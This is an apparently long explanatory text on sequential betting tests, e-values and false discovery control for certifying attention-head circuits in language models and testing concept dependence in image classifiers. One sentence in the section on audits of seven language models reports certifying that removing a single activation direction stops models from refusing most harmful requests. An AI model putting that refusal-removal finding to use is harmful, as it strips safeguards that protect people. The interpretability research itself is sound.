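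Correcting for many components requires fewer extra runs than the threshold suggests, because wealth grows exponentially. Certifying a success rate above 0.90 when the true rate is 0.95 takes at least 179 runs on average for one claim, and 477 at the corrected level. At 2,000 runs, the half-width of Hoeffding's bound with divided error rises only from 0.070 to 0.078.

With probability at least 95%, all 144 confidence sequences contain their true values at every sample size. Without further correction, the researcher can therefore drop heads whose upper limits are below another head's lower limit, use the remaining runs on the leading heads that are still close, and report the top head with its interval.

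Bonferroni correction is wasteful when many heads have real effects, because the twentieth head has to meet the same standard as the first. Asiaee recommends Bonferroni-corrected sequences for scans, but notes that they are most wasteful when a researcher tests components one by one. He names false discovery control with e-values as the next step.

### Reporting a list with e-values

Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg introduced the false discovery rate in 1995, along with a rule for controlling it. Their rule used p-values. A p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, adapted the rule to e-values. For K tests, it has three steps:

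1. Sort the e-values from largest to smallest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least K/(kα).
3. Report the k hypotheses with the largest e-values.

With 144 heads and α = 0.1, the k-th largest e-value must reach 1,440/k. Suppose five heads have the e-values in the table and the other 139 are all below 10.

| Rank k | e-value | Required, 1,440/k | Large enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
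| 1 | 2,000 | 1,440 | yes |
| 2 | 900 | 720 | yes |
| 3 | 500 | 480 | yes |
| 4 | 300 | 360 | no |
| 5 | 100 | 288 | no |

The requirement is lowest at k = 144, where it is 10, so no k above 3 works and the researcher reports three heads. With Bonferroni at the same level, each reported head would need a value of at least 1,440, and the researcher could report only one.

The rule uses the largest k that works, so missing the threshold for a smaller k doesn't matter. If the second e-value were 600 instead of 900, it would be below 720, but all three e-values would still be above 480 and the researcher would still report all three heads.

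The proof is short:

1. Suppose the researcher reports R heads. Each has an e-value e of at least K/(Rα), so 1/R is at most αe/K.
2. Each false claim adds 1/R to the share of false claims. The share is therefore at most α/K times the sum of the e-values of all heads whose null hypothesis is true.
3. Each of those e-values has a mean of at most 1, and there are at most K of them. The expected share is therefore at most α.

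The number of runs saved grows with the number of real effects. Suppose 20 heads matter and each gambler's wealth grows by 5% per run. All 20 reach Bonferroni's threshold of 1,440 after 150 runs, but they reach the lower threshold of 1,440/20 = 72 after 88 runs.

The proof also covers shorter lists. Ramdas and colleagues point out that a researcher may report any set of S hypotheses whose e-values are all at least K/(Sα), for example only heads in the later layers. But the threshold is higher for a shorter list. If the researcher leaves out the head with an e-value of 2,000, the heads with 900 and 500 would each need at least 720, so the head with 500 must be dropped too. The head with 900 would then need at least 1,440, so the researcher could not report it either.

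Small flaws in the e-values weaken the guarantee only slightly. If their means under the null hypothesis can be as high as 1.05 instead of 1, the upper bound on the false discovery rate rises from 0.10 to 0.105.

### Sharing prompts between heads

Scores from different heads on the same sentence pair tend to be correlated, because a pair that is unusual for one head is often unusual for others. The guarantee still holds, because the proof only adds up means, and the mean of a sum is the sum of the means whether or not the quantities are independent. The researcher can therefore test all 144 heads on the same sentence pairs. All 144 patched runs for a pair can use the same clean run and corrupted run, so each pair takes 146 forward passes instead of 432.

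The original rule for p-values, by contrast, requires an assumption about how the tests depend on each other. It keeps its level if they are independent or have a particular kind of positive dependence. Otherwise, the false discovery rate can reach 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K times the stated level, a factor of about 5.6 for 144 heads. Ramdas and Wang credit this result to Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli in 2001.

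### Stopping one head because of another

A researcher who monitors the whole scan might stop as soon as three heads qualify. The stopping time for each head then depends on the results for the other heads. Every e-process must therefore remain an e-value when the decision to stop uses the joint history, meaning everything the researcher has seen about all the heads.

*Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) gives a small example of how this can fail. A gambler bets on a sequence of fair games. Each win multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.5, and each loss multiplies it by 0.5. Another data stream reveals each result one step early. The researcher lets the gambler play the second game only if that stream shows it will be a win.

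| First game | Second game | Games played | Final wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| win | win | 2 | 2.25 |
| win | loss | 1 | 1.50 |
| loss | win | 2 | 0.75 |
| loss | loss | 1 | 0.50 |

The four cases are equally likely, so the average final wealth is 1.25, and the gambler's total is no longer an e-value.

The same thing could happen in a scan if the researcher tests one head further down a shared list of prompts than another. If head B fails on prompt 101, that hints at how head A will do on it, and the researcher could stop just before head A's bet. Testing every head on a prompt before looking at any of the results prevents this. In general, scores on the same prompt may depend on each other in any way, but once the researcher has chosen the next prompt and interventions, earlier results must give no further information about the next scores. Prompts drawn independently at random meet this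 condition.

He and colleagues warn of a related mistake, testing a second candidate only on prompts where the first one failed. The second candidate then gets too many difficult prompts.

Reading ahead is safe under Bonferroni because it doesn't change the chance that a gambler's wealth ever reaches the threshold. Under the e-value rule, reading ahead could inflate the false discovery rate by up to the same factor as for dependent p-values. If some heads must run ahead of others, the researcher can restore the guarantee by taking the square root of each head's highest wealth so far, subtracting 1, and using the result in place of the head's wealth. This greatly reduces large values, so a wealth of 2,000 becomes about 44.

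### Heads that drop off the list

More data can also remove a head from the list. Suppose that after another 100 runs the e-value of 900 has fallen to 450, while the others haven't changed. The three largest are now 2,000, 500 and 450. The third is below its threshold of 480 and the second is below its threshold of 720, so only the head with 2,000 remains. The head with 500 is dropped even though its own e-value hasn't changed.

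Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide (2025), in *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes*, argue that a researcher should never have reason to regret collecting more data. This already holds for a single claim, because wealth that has once reached 1/α is sufficient evidence even if it later falls. But applying the list rule to each head's highest wealth breaks the rule's guarantee. In an example with two hypotheses, the false discovery rate rose to about 1.08 times the stated level, though in a simulation with 200 hypotheses it stayed below that level. The square-root adjustment restores the guarantee, but it missed appreciably more real effects in the same simulation.

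A less demanding option is to freeze a head, which means the researcher stops betting on it while continuing with the others. This is valid because the guarantee holds even if each e-process has its own stopping time. The researcher has to decide to freeze a head before seeing how its next score changes its wealth.

Tavyrikov and colleagues also describe closed e-BH, a newer version of the e-value rule that reports every hypothesis the original would and sometimes more. Closed e-BH has the same problem with highest values.

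### When hypotheses arrive one at a time

These rules require K, the number of tests, but that number isn't known in advance when a researcher follows up results or when an AI agent writes new hypotheses in each round, like the agent Haklay and colleagues tested. Online testing, which Dean Foster and Robert Stine introduced in 2008, handles hypotheses that arrive one at a time, with a decision on each before the next arrives.

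Xu and Ramdas give a rule for e-values. The researcher chooses in advance a series of positive numbers γ_1, γ_2, … that add up to at most 1. Hypothesis t gets the error level

α_t = α × γ_t × (claims so far + 1),

and the researcher makes the claim if its e-value is at least 1/α_t. Take α = 0.1 and γ_t = 1/(t(t + 1)). The first hypothesis then needs an e-value of 20. The second needs 60, or 30 if the first succeeded. The tenth needs 1,100 if there have been no claims, but only 220 after four. Each success makes later claims easier, because one error in a longer list is a smaller share.

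The proof resembles the one for a fixed list. Once the researcher makes a claim about hypothesis t, the list has at least (claims so far + 1) entries. If the claim is false, it adds at most 1/(claims so far + 1) to the share, which is at most α × γ_t times the e-value of t. Since that e-value has a mean of at most 1, hypothesis t adds at most α × γ_t on average, and these amounts add up to at most α. Again, the tests may depend on each other in any way. The corresponding rule for p-values needs an extra correction that grows with the logarithm of the number of tests, and it made fewer discoveries in simulations by Xu and Ramdas.

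Because each decision is final, the number of claims can depend on the order in which the e-values arrive. Suppose a researcher expects at most 144 hypotheses and sets every γ to 1/144, so that the threshold is 1,440 divided by (claims so far + 1). If the five e-values from the earlier table arrive from largest to smallest, the researcher makes three claims, as before. If they arrive from smallest to largest, 100, 300, 500 and 900 all fall short of 1,440, and the researcher claims only the head with 2,000. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *An online generalization of the (e-)Benjamini-Hochberg procedure*, developed a method that can later claim hypotheses it had passed over, though it never withdraws a claim. With such a method, the researcher could add the heads with 900 and 500 once the 2,000 had arrived.

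As with a pilot, the runs that suggested a hypothesis can't count towards its e-value, so the evidence has to come from new runs.

### One claim about many candidates

A circuit search often aims to establish one claim instead of a list, for example that some set of at most three heads succeeds on more than 90% of prompts. The researcher then only has to limit the chance of asserting this claim falsely, not the false discovery rate. The null hypothesis is that every candidate set has a success rate of 90% or lower. He and colleagues tested 470 candidate sets for GPT-2 small.

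If each run tests one candidate on a freshly drawn prompt pair, the researcher can combine the 470 gamblers' totals into one e-process by multiplying or averaging them. Multiplying works badly because most candidates are poor and their gamblers tend to lose money. If 469 gamblers have each lost just 10%, the product of their totals is about 3.5 × 10^−22, and the gambler on the good set would have to reach about 6 × 10^22 to bring the full product to 20. With averaging, that gambler needs 470 × 20 = 9,400 to bring the average to 20, even if all the others have lost everything. An average of e-values is also valid when candidates share prompts, but a product generally is not.

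He and colleagues call their averaging rule a witness certificate, because one good candidate is enough to prove the claim. They compared it with multiplication on identical sequences of interventions. Multiplication needed 4.5 to 16 times as many interventions as averaging in small recurrent networks and 5 to 143 times as many in six language models. A Bonferroni correction over the candidates, using a similar measure of evidence, needed 0.7 to 1.5 times as many. Nearly all of the reduction therefore comes from requiring only one good candidate, and the choice between averaging and Bonferroni makes little difference.

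The number of interventions a search needs depends less on the number of candidates than on how far the best candidate's success rate is from the threshold. In GPT-2 small, where the best set of three heads succeeds on 90.5% of prompt pairs, the typical certification at 90% took 93,916 interventions. In another model of the same design, where the best pair of heads succeeds on 97.5%, it took 391. The first search had 470 candidates and the second had 106, which explains very little of this 240-fold difference.

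A successful certification doesn't always identify a particular set. If ten sets each had a wealth of 940 and the other 460 had zero, the average would be 20. The researcher could then assert that at least one set works, but none of the ten would have passed the test on its own.

He and colleagues checked the error rate in the hardest case, where all 42 candidate sets of a recurrent network lie exactly at the threshold and a batch readout is almost always wrong. The averaging rule made a false claim in 706 of 50,000 simulated audits, or 1.4%, which is below the stated level of 5%, even though each audit allowed up to 10 million interventions. In another 3,600 simulated audits, which tested false claims about the six language models, the rule accepted none of them.

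### Candidates that a search proposes as it goes

A researcher can list 470 sets, but a larger model has far too many sets of up to ten or so heads to list. The largest class in the audits by He and colleagues had about 10^26 sets. If the gambler divided the starting money equally among them, the money on the right set would have to grow by a factor of about 2 × 10^27 to bring the total to 20.

He and colleagues avoid this by dividing the money in the order in which a search proposes candidates. The gambler starts with one unit of cash. When the search proposes its j-th candidate, the gambler opens an account for it with 1/(j(j + 1)) of the starting money. These shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and they add up to 1, so the cash never runs out however long the search goes on. The table shows how much each account must grow to reach 20 on its own. The last column compares the number of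 runs this takes with the number for a single set chosen in advance, if wealth grows at the same rate.

| Candidate | Starting share | Required e-value | Relative number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single set chosen in advance | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| First proposed | 1/2 | 40 | 1.2 |
| Third proposed | 1/12 | 240 | 1.8 |
| Thousandth proposed | about 1/1,000,000 | about 20 million | 5.6 |
| Any of 10^26 sets with equal shares | 10^−26 | 2 × 10^27 | 21 |

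The number of runs needed on a good set depends on how early the search proposes it, not on how many sets the search could have proposed. Even if the search proposes 999 useless sets first, it needs only about a quarter as many runs on the good set as it would with equal shares.

This works only if the gambler uses each account to bet solely on runs made after its candidate was proposed. Suppose every set has a success rate of exactly 0.90, and the search proposes the one that did best on 100 prompts. Its better results on those prompts were luck, and counting them would inflate the account. On later runs the set has no advantage, so every bet on it is fair. The search can use gradients, a researcher's hunch or even earlier results from the same certification. It must not use the prompts for future runs, and the gambler must not change a candidate's share after the proposal.

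A researcher could instead pick one set after the search and test it alone on new prompts, which requires an e-value of only 20. This takes slightly fewer prompts if the choice is right, but the test fails if the choice is wrong. Dividing the stake lets the researcher test several sets together and add new ones along the way.

### Showing that no smaller set works

Showing that the smallest circuit has three heads requires finding one set of three heads that suffices and ruling out every set of one or two heads.

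To certify the second claim, the researcher assigns each smaller set its own gambler, who bets that the set's success rate is below 0.90. The researcher asserts the claim once every gambler has reached 20, and does not need to correct for the number of sets. If the claim is false, at least one smaller set has a success rate of 0.90 or more. The researcher can then assert the claim only if that set's gambler reaches 20, which has at most a 5% chance of happening.

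The claim takes many interventions because the researcher has to test every set, though each set that clearly fails needs very few. A gambler who bets that the success rate is below 0.90 can gain up to a factor of 10 from a single failure, so two failures can be enough to reach 20. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with about half a billion parameters, has 336 attention heads, which form 56,280 pairs. On a multiple-choice task, He and colleagues ruled out all the single heads with 672 interventions and all the pairs with 112,560, exactly two for each set. Certifying that some set of three heads suffices took 160 interventions. Ruling out every set of three would take at least 12.5 million, which is why they didn't go beyond pairs.

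### Audits of seven language models

He and colleagues then applied these methods to models for which nobody had a table of exact answers. They used seven instruction-tuned models from three families, with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters, and three tasks: indirect-object identification, naming a country's capital, and answering a multiple-choice question about an object's colour. Not every model did every task, so there were 16 combinations of model and task. As in their GPT-2 experiments, they intervened by interchanging heads at the last token.

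For each combination, the audit had five stages:

1. **Search.** They measured the effect of each head on 256 prompt pairs and built up promising sets from the most influential heads.
2. **Pilot.** They estimated the success rates of the best sets, usually on 4,000 further pairs.
3. **Registration.** They wrote down claims of the form "some set of at most k heads succeeds more often than τ", for seven thresholds τ from 0.5 to 0.98. Each claim listed up to six candidate sets in order of their pilot results, with shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and a predicted range for the number of interventions.
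4. **Certification.** Each intervention used a newly drawn prompt pair, and the audit stopped when the combined wealth reached 20 or the budget ran out.
5. **Validation.** They measured the success rate of each certified set on another 5,000 to 20,000 pairs.

They registered 224 claims and audited 223, leaving one out because it was predicted to need more interventions than their limit allowed. They certified 220, using between 32 and 45,329 interventions for each. The other three were claims of more than 98% success in the smallest model. The sets they tested for these claims succeeded on 98.04% to 98.10% of prompts, so the claims may well be true. But at a true rate of 98.05%, certifying such a claim would take at least about 470,000 interventions on average, and the limit was 200,000.

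The success rate was high partly because He and colleagues registered a claim only if the pilot result was already above the threshold. The validation results are better evidence that the certified claims are true. All 220 certified sets were above their thresholds on the new prompts, and for 215 of them, the lower end of a 99% interval was also above the threshold.

Each claim has its own 5% error level, with no correction for auditing 224 of them. However, the e-value rule for lists gives a guarantee for the whole collection. All 220 certified claims ended with an e-value of at least 20, so the expected share of false claims among them is at most 224/(220 × 20), or about 5.1%. This bound is close to 5% because nearly every audited claim was certified.

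The predictions of how many interventions each claim would need were also good. The actual number fell within the registered range for 196 of the 220 certified claims, or 89%. The ranges were meant to include 80% of outcomes, so they were a little wide. However, claims about the same model and task often share candidate sets, so the 220 claims are not independent tests of the method. Dividing the stake equally among all possible sets would typically have taken 3.4 times as many interventions, and more than ten times as many for 16 of the claims.

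They also certified all 118 claims that no smaller set suffices. This took 2.3 million interventions, compared with about 335,000 for the 220 claims that some set suffices. The table shows the certified circuit sizes at a threshold of 0.90. A range means that the upper and lower limits didn't meet.

| Model | Attention heads | Indirect object | Capital city | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
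| SmolLM2 360M | 480 | 3 | 3–5 | – |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 336 | 3–4 | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 336 | 3–5 | 2 | 3 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 768 | 2–4 | 2–6 | 2–3 |
| Granite 3.1 2B | 1,280 | 2–4 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 576 | 3–6 | 3 | 3–4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 784 | 2–7 | – | – |

An exact size depends on two or three certified claims, so its chance of error is up to 10% or 15%. The ranges are wide in the larger models because there were too many pairs to rule out, which left the lower limit at two. For the other wide ranges, the search may have missed a smaller set that works, or no such set may exist.

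Models that perform equally well can have circuits of different sizes. Three Qwen2.5 models name the right capital almost every time, but the circuit has two heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and three in both the smaller and the larger model. These counts come from replacing head outputs only at the last token, so they exclude the heads that processed the earlier part of the prompt.

He and colleagues used the same procedure to certify, in several of the models, that removing a single direction from the model's activations stops it from refusing most harmful requests. That audit tested directions instead of sets of heads. The method needed no other change because it requires only a stream of successes and failures from each candidate.

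## Testing whether a prediction depends on a concept

The claims so far have been about the mean score of an intervention. Researchers also ask whether a model's output depends on a concept people can name, such as whether an image classifier's score for "zebra" depends on how stripy the picture is. The null hypothesis is that the two are independent, so knowing one gives no information about the other. In *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, Teneggi and Sulam (2024) tested such claims by betting, two years before Asiaee applied betting to circuits.

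### Three kinds of independence

The classifiers use vision-language models such as CLIP, which turn images and text into vectors in a shared space. An encoder turns an image into a vector H, its embedding, and a classifier g computes the class score Ŷ = g(H). Z_j, the amount of concept j in the image, is the inner product of H and the vector for the concept's name. The user chooses the concepts, typically about 20, and Z_(−j) stands for the amounts of all of them except j. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of".

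| Null hypothesis | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Ŷ ⊥ Z_j | Across all images, the concept gives no information about the score |
| Global conditional | Ŷ ⊥ Z_j given Z_(−j) | The concept adds nothing to what the other concepts already reveal |
| Local conditional | g(H_(S+j)) and g(H_S) have the same distribution | For one image, fixing concept j as well as the concepts in S doesn't change the scores |

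The score for "dog" might depend on "stick" globally, because dogs often appear with sticks, but be independent of it given "tail" and "paws". A single image has only one score, so the local hypothesis is defined using randomly drawn embeddings. H_S matches the image on a chosen set S of concepts, and H_(S+j) also matches it on concept j.

For a linear classifier, checking whether the concept's vector is at right angles to the classifier's weights can't replace testing whether the prediction is independent of the concept. Teneggi and Sulam prove that in three or more dimensions, neither property implies the other. For example, if embeddings are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, any two coordinate axes are at right angles, but when one coordinate is 0.9, the other can't exceed 0.44.

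### The bet, step by step

For the global hypothesis they use the sequential kernel independence test, which Podkopaev, Blöbaum and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Sequential Kernelized Independence Testing*. The test takes images two at a time:

1. Record the class score and concept value of both images, (y₁, z₁) and (y₂, z₂).
2. Swap the concept values to get (y₁, z₂) and (y₂, z₁). This breaks any link between score and concept.
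3. Apply a function ρ, learned only from earlier images, that tends to be higher for real pairs than for swapped ones.
4. Compute the payoff κ = tanh(ρ(y₁, z₁) + ρ(y₂, z₂) − ρ(y₁, z₂) − ρ(y₂, z₁)). The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1.
5. Multiply the wealth by 1 + λκ, where λ is a bet chosen before seeing the two images.
6. Reject the null hypothesis if the wealth has reached 1/α. Otherwise update ρ and λ and take the next two images.

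The function ρ is built from a kernel, a formula k(a, b) that measures how similar two values are. For a score y and a concept value z, ρ is the average of k(yᵢ, y) × k(zᵢ, z) over past images, minus the product of the separate averages of k(yᵢ, y) and k(zᵢ, z). It is high for combinations of y and z that have occurred more often than they would if the score and the concept were independent.

The simplest kernel is the linear one, k(a, b) = ab, which reduces the payoff to tanh(c × (y₁ − y₂) × (z₁ − z₂)), where c is the covariance of score and concept in past images. Suppose c is 0.5, the two class scores are 3 and 1, and the stripe values are 0.8 and 0.2. The payoff is tanh(0.6) ≈ 0.54, and a bet of 0.5 increases the wealth by 27%. If the scores were swapped, so that the stripier image had the lower one, the payoff would be −0.54 and the wealth would fall by 27%.

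Under the null hypothesis that score and concept are independent, the real and swapped pairs can trade places without changing the probabilities. This reverses the sign of the difference inside tanh, and tanh(−d) = −tanh(d), so every gain has an equally likely loss of the same size, whatever the kernel. The payoff therefore has mean zero, the wealth is a test martingale, and Ville's inequality limits the probability of a false rejection to α. A badly learned ρ makes the test slower but not invalid, as long as ρ is learned without the two images in the current bet.

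The linear kernel can miss dependence between variables whose covariance is zero. Teneggi and Sulam use a Gaussian kernel in their image experiments. This kernel is large only when two values are close, and it can detect dependence of any shape.

### Resampling a concept given the others

Swapping values between images also removes the dependence among concepts, so it doesn't work for the conditional hypothesis. Teneggi and Sulam instead adapt the conditional randomisation test, which Emmanuel Candès and colleagues proposed in 2018. For each image, they draw a substitute value of concept j from its distribution given the image's other concept values, without using the class score. Under the null hypothesis, the real value and the substitute are interchangeable, so the payoff again has mean zero.

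The original test resamples the whole dataset a hundred times or more, while the betting version needs one substitute per image and stops when it rejects the null hypothesis. *Model-X Sequential Testing for Conditional Independence via Testing by Betting* (Shaer, Maman and Romano, 2022) had already introduced such a version, with a payoff based on a model's prediction errors.

The conditional tests have a weakness, because they need the distribution of one concept given the others, which nobody knows. Teneggi and Sulam estimate it by weighting training images according to how closely their other concept values match the current image's. They draw one training image at random, by weight, and use its value of concept j, plus a little noise, as the substitute. They set the weights to give an effective sample size of 2,000 images. On Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, this is about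 a fifth of the 9,469 training images, so many of them can't be close matches. The real value of "stick" will then fit the image's "tail" and "paws" better than the substitute does, and the gambler can profit from the mismatch even if the null hypothesis is true.

Even a small mismatch can weaken the guarantee against false rejections. If it gives the payoff a mean of 0.001 instead of 0, the expected wealth of a gambler who always bets 0.5 grows by 0.05% per image. Over 800 images, the maximum in Teneggi and Sulam's main conditional tests on photographs, this raises the limit on false rejections from 5% to about 7.5%. With a mean of 0.01, the limit exceeds 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything.

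*Anytime Valid Tests of Conditional Independence Under Model-X* (Grünwald, Henzi and Lardy, 2022) shows that its sequential test has the same worst-case excess as the original test when the maximum sample size is the same, so continuous checking does not cause the excess. This limit covers every possible payoff, so it can be much higher than the actual excess for a particular one.

*Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models* (Reyero-Lobo, Meziu and colleagues, 2026) derives a better limit on the excess for payoffs that compare a model's prediction error on the real and substitute values. The excess at each step depends on the product of the error in the substitute's distribution and the model's remaining reliance on the variable under test. If the null hypothesis is true, a good model learns to ignore that variable, so a poor substitute hardly changes its predictions.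 In a simple linear example, the excess shrinks like 1/n², whereas a limit based only on the substitute's distribution shrinks like 1/√n. This matters in a long experiment because the sum of 1/n² stays finite while the sum of 1/√n grows without limit. The result doesn't directly cover Teneggi and Sulam's kernel payoff.

*Semi-knockoffs* (Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial, 2026) makes weaker assumptions. For continuous variables, it needs only their conditional averages instead of their full distribution, but it uses p-values instead of bets. Some assumption is unavoidable, because Shah and Peters (2020) proved that a test valid for every continuous distribution satisfying conditional independence can't detect any dependence more often than its false-rejection rate.

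Even a perfect sampler would leave another problem, because the concept values are only summaries of the image. *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing* (2026) explains that two quantities can be independent given some information but dependent given a summary of it. In its experiment on generated text, where the null hypothesis was exactly true, the standard test was biased with every summary tried. Similarly, a classifier's score could be independent of "stick" given the animal's actual tail and paws, but not given CLIP's estimates of them.

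### What the time to rejection means

Rejecting independence does not by itself show much about how strong the dependence is, because with enough data a test can detect very weak dependence. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) gives an example from fixed-sample tests. After a procedure had removed most information about a concept from text representations, a test rejected independence in none of 20 samples of 1,000 texts, but in 13 of 20 samples of 5,000.

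Teneggi and Sulam also rank concepts by how soon each test rejects, averaged over 100 repetitions. Stronger dependence tends to produce larger payoffs, so the wealth grows faster and the test rejects sooner. Podkopaev and colleagues support this link between dependence and growth with a proof that, in the original global test, the wealth eventually grows at least at a rate that depends on the strength of the dependence. Teneggi and Sulam leave guarantees on rejection times for their own tests to future work.

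The error level α limits false rejections but not mistakes in the ranking, which can change with the kernel, the bets and the number of images. The ranking also doesn't measure how much a concept changes the score. A concept with a huge effect in 1% of images may take longer to detect than one with a mild effect in all of them.

To control the false discovery rate, they use a version of the e-value rule for lists based on the first time each concept's wealth crossed the relevant threshold, even if the wealth later fell. This is equivalent to using each concept's highest wealth so far, which can break the guarantee, as it did for lists of heads. Applying the standard rule to every concept's wealth at one common stopping time avoids this problem for the global tests.

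### Experiments with known answers

Teneggi and Sulam first simulated three normally distributed concepts and a response that depended on them in a known way. They ran each test 100 times on up to 1,000 samples. Without dependence, the tests' error rate stayed within the 5% level, and stronger dependence led to faster rejection. But the conditional test never rejected when it used a linear kernel, however strong the dependence.

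For a harder case, they trained a network on 50,000 images of coloured digits until it counted each kind with over 99% accuracy. They then tested whether the predicted number of red threes depended on the other digits. The number of red threes in an image was random, with an extra one appearing with probability 0.9 if the number of orange threes times the number of green fives was at least 3, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. Blue twos and purple sevens were unrelated to red threes, and the global test stayed within its allowed error rate for both. The conditional test also gave the right answers with the Gaussian kernel, but with only 100 images it ranked blue twos above green fives. The local test correctly found that green fives mattered only in images with orange threes.

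Both experiments drew substitutes from the exact conditional distribution. They therefore show that the betting works, but they don't measure how often the tests err with an estimated distribution, which a researcher would have to use on real images.

### Experiments on photographs

Teneggi and Sulam tested eight vision-language models on photographs of animals. For each of ten species, they chose ten attributes the animal has, such as "stripes" for the zebra, and ten it lacks. They compared their method's rankings with those of a simpler method, which trains a linear model on the concept values and ranks concepts by their weights. The table shows how many of each method's top ten attributes the animal has, and how well each method's rankings agree across the eight models, on a scale from −1 to 1.

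| Method | Correct attributes in the top ten | Agreement between models |
|---|---|---|
| Global test | 6.5 | 0.50 |
| Conditional test | 5.7 | 0.46 |
| Linear model | 5.3 | 0.36 |
| Random order | 5 | about 0 |

The global test did best, but it was only modestly better than chance. Part of the reason may be that the evaluation treats attributes an animal lacks as irrelevant to its class score. If images with a lot of "water" reliably get lower zebra scores, the zebra score does depend on water, so rejecting independence is correct even though the evaluation counts it as an error.

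The local test did much better on photographs of birds. For each of 100 images, the experiment tested seven traits that the bird had and seven that it lacked, according to human annotators. The F1 score, which combines the share of reported traits that were present with the share of present traits that were reported, was 0.93 when S contained one concept and 0.88 when it contained four. But the seven present traits were chosen because they were much more common in that bird's species than in other birds. Restricting the sample to images with such a trait raises the share of that species, so the class score was almost certain to change.

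They also counted a trait as important if the test rejected in more than 5% of its repetitions. With 100 independent repetitions, a trait with a true rejection rate of exactly 5% would be counted as important about 38% of the time. This is the same mistake as comparing a circuit's observed success rate with a threshold and ignoring its uncertainty.

### Dependence is not use

The digit experiment also shows that these tests can't establish whether a network uses a concept to make its prediction. A network that counts red threes almost perfectly doesn't need to use green fives. Its output still depends on them statistically, because images with more green fives tend to contain more red threes. Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the pixels behind a prediction, marked only the red threes. Teneggi and Sulam consider this a shortcoming, but it is probably a more accurate picture of what the network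 uses.

*Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) builds on this line of work and separates the two questions. It tests groups of a network's internal units, using fixed-sample p-values and a limit on the family-wise error rate. In a simulation, 16 of 32 units carried information about the outcome, but the network used only eight of them. Tests on the units' activations detected both used and unused units. Tests on relevance scores, which estimate how much each unit contributes to the output, detected only the eight the network used. In a real network that predicts the activity of DNA sequences, the relevance tests selected 112 of 352 units.

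Similar care is needed with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned set. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tested 512 features of Pythia-70M, a small language model, against decoys that imitate their correlations but carry no extra information about whether a film review is positive. He selected 129 features at a target false discovery rate of 10%. The true rate could be higher, because the decoys come from a normal distribution and some of the features, which are inactive on about 95% of the sentences, do not follow one. The test also uses the human label of each review, not the model's output, so a selected feature may not affect what the model does.

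Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that associations alone generally can't determine what an intervention will do. Two models can give the same outputs on every natural input and still respond differently when an intervention pushes their activations in a direction that natural inputs never take. Guo, Li and Chen also tested predictions in four pairs of models and autoencoders. When removing a feature had an effect, predictions from the model's gradients got the direction of the effect right in 91% to 97% of cases. Predictions from a linear fit between feature and output were right in 17% to 35%.

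## Checking a reported guarantee

Suppose a paper reports that a circuit's success rate is above 0.90, at an error level of 5% and with a final wealth of 25. This guarantee holds only if the researcher drew the data and placed the bets as the underlying theorem requires. A reader with the log of runs can check most of this.

### Prompts that repeat

Suppose the claim is false because the true success rate is exactly 0.90. The researcher has a file of 200 prompts, and by luck 186 of them (93%) succeed. The chance of a result at least this good is about 9%. With a constant bet of 0.33, the best bet for a rate of 0.93, the gambler's wealth is 3.0 at the end of the file. If the code then starts the file again, the wealth reaches 9.1 after the second pass and 27.6 after the third, and the researcher certifies the false claim.

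The network is deterministic, so the later passes only repeat the scores from the first. The bets are fair only if the next score has a mean of 0.90 given the history, but on the second pass the history already contains the next score. A reader can detect this fault if the log has more runs than distinct prompts.

The researcher can repair the guarantee by counting each prompt once, which leaves the wealth at 3.0, and generating new prompts. Alternatively, the researcher can limit the claim to the prompts in the file. Drawing prompts at random from the file gives a valid bound on the file's success rate, which is 93%. Drawing at random without repeats gives a tighter bound if the researcher adjusts the bets as in the earlier example of 2,048 prompt pairs. Ramdas and colleagues report that this method has worked well in election audits, where the ballots are a finite population.

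### Prompts from a few templates

Prompts can also resemble each other without being identical. He and colleagues built their prompt pairs for GPT-2 small from 12 templates and 149 names. Suppose a researcher writes 100 prompts from each of 12 templates, and the scores of two prompts from the same template have a correlation of 0.1. A tenth of the variance in the scores then comes from differences between templates. Each prompt shares its template with 99 others, so the variance of the average is

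(σ² / 1,200) × (1 + 99 × 0.1) = σ² / 110.

The 1,200 prompts give about as much evidence about new templates as 110 independent prompts would. Writing more prompts from the same 12 templates hardly helps, because they can never give more evidence than 12 / 0.1 = 120 independent prompts.

This doesn't affect a claim about the 12 templates themselves, as long as the researcher draws the template at random for each run. It also doesn't affect the claims He and colleagues made about GPT-2 small, because those concern a fixed set of prompt pairs. The problem arises when a researcher extends the claim to the indirect-object task in general.

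Comparing the templates' average success rates shows how strongly prompts from the same template are correlated. At a success rate of 0.95, averages of 100 independent prompts would have a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.1 between prompts from the same template, the standard deviation would be about 7 percentage points.

The fix is to use more templates, ideally a new one for each run. Twelve are too few to certify a success rate of 0.90 on new templates without further assumptions, even if every prompt succeeds. If one template in ten failed completely, the true rate would be at most 0.90, but a random choice of 12 templates would miss all the bad ones 28% of the time. It takes 29 templates to bring that chance below 5%.

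### Restarts and changes of plan

A gambler whose wealth has fallen to 0.4 needs a fifty-fold gain to reach 20. The researcher may then dismiss the earlier runs as a warm-up and start again from 1. Each restart adds another chance of error, and five attempts can raise the total probability of error from 5% to 23%. Missing run numbers or unused random seeds are typical signs of such restarts.

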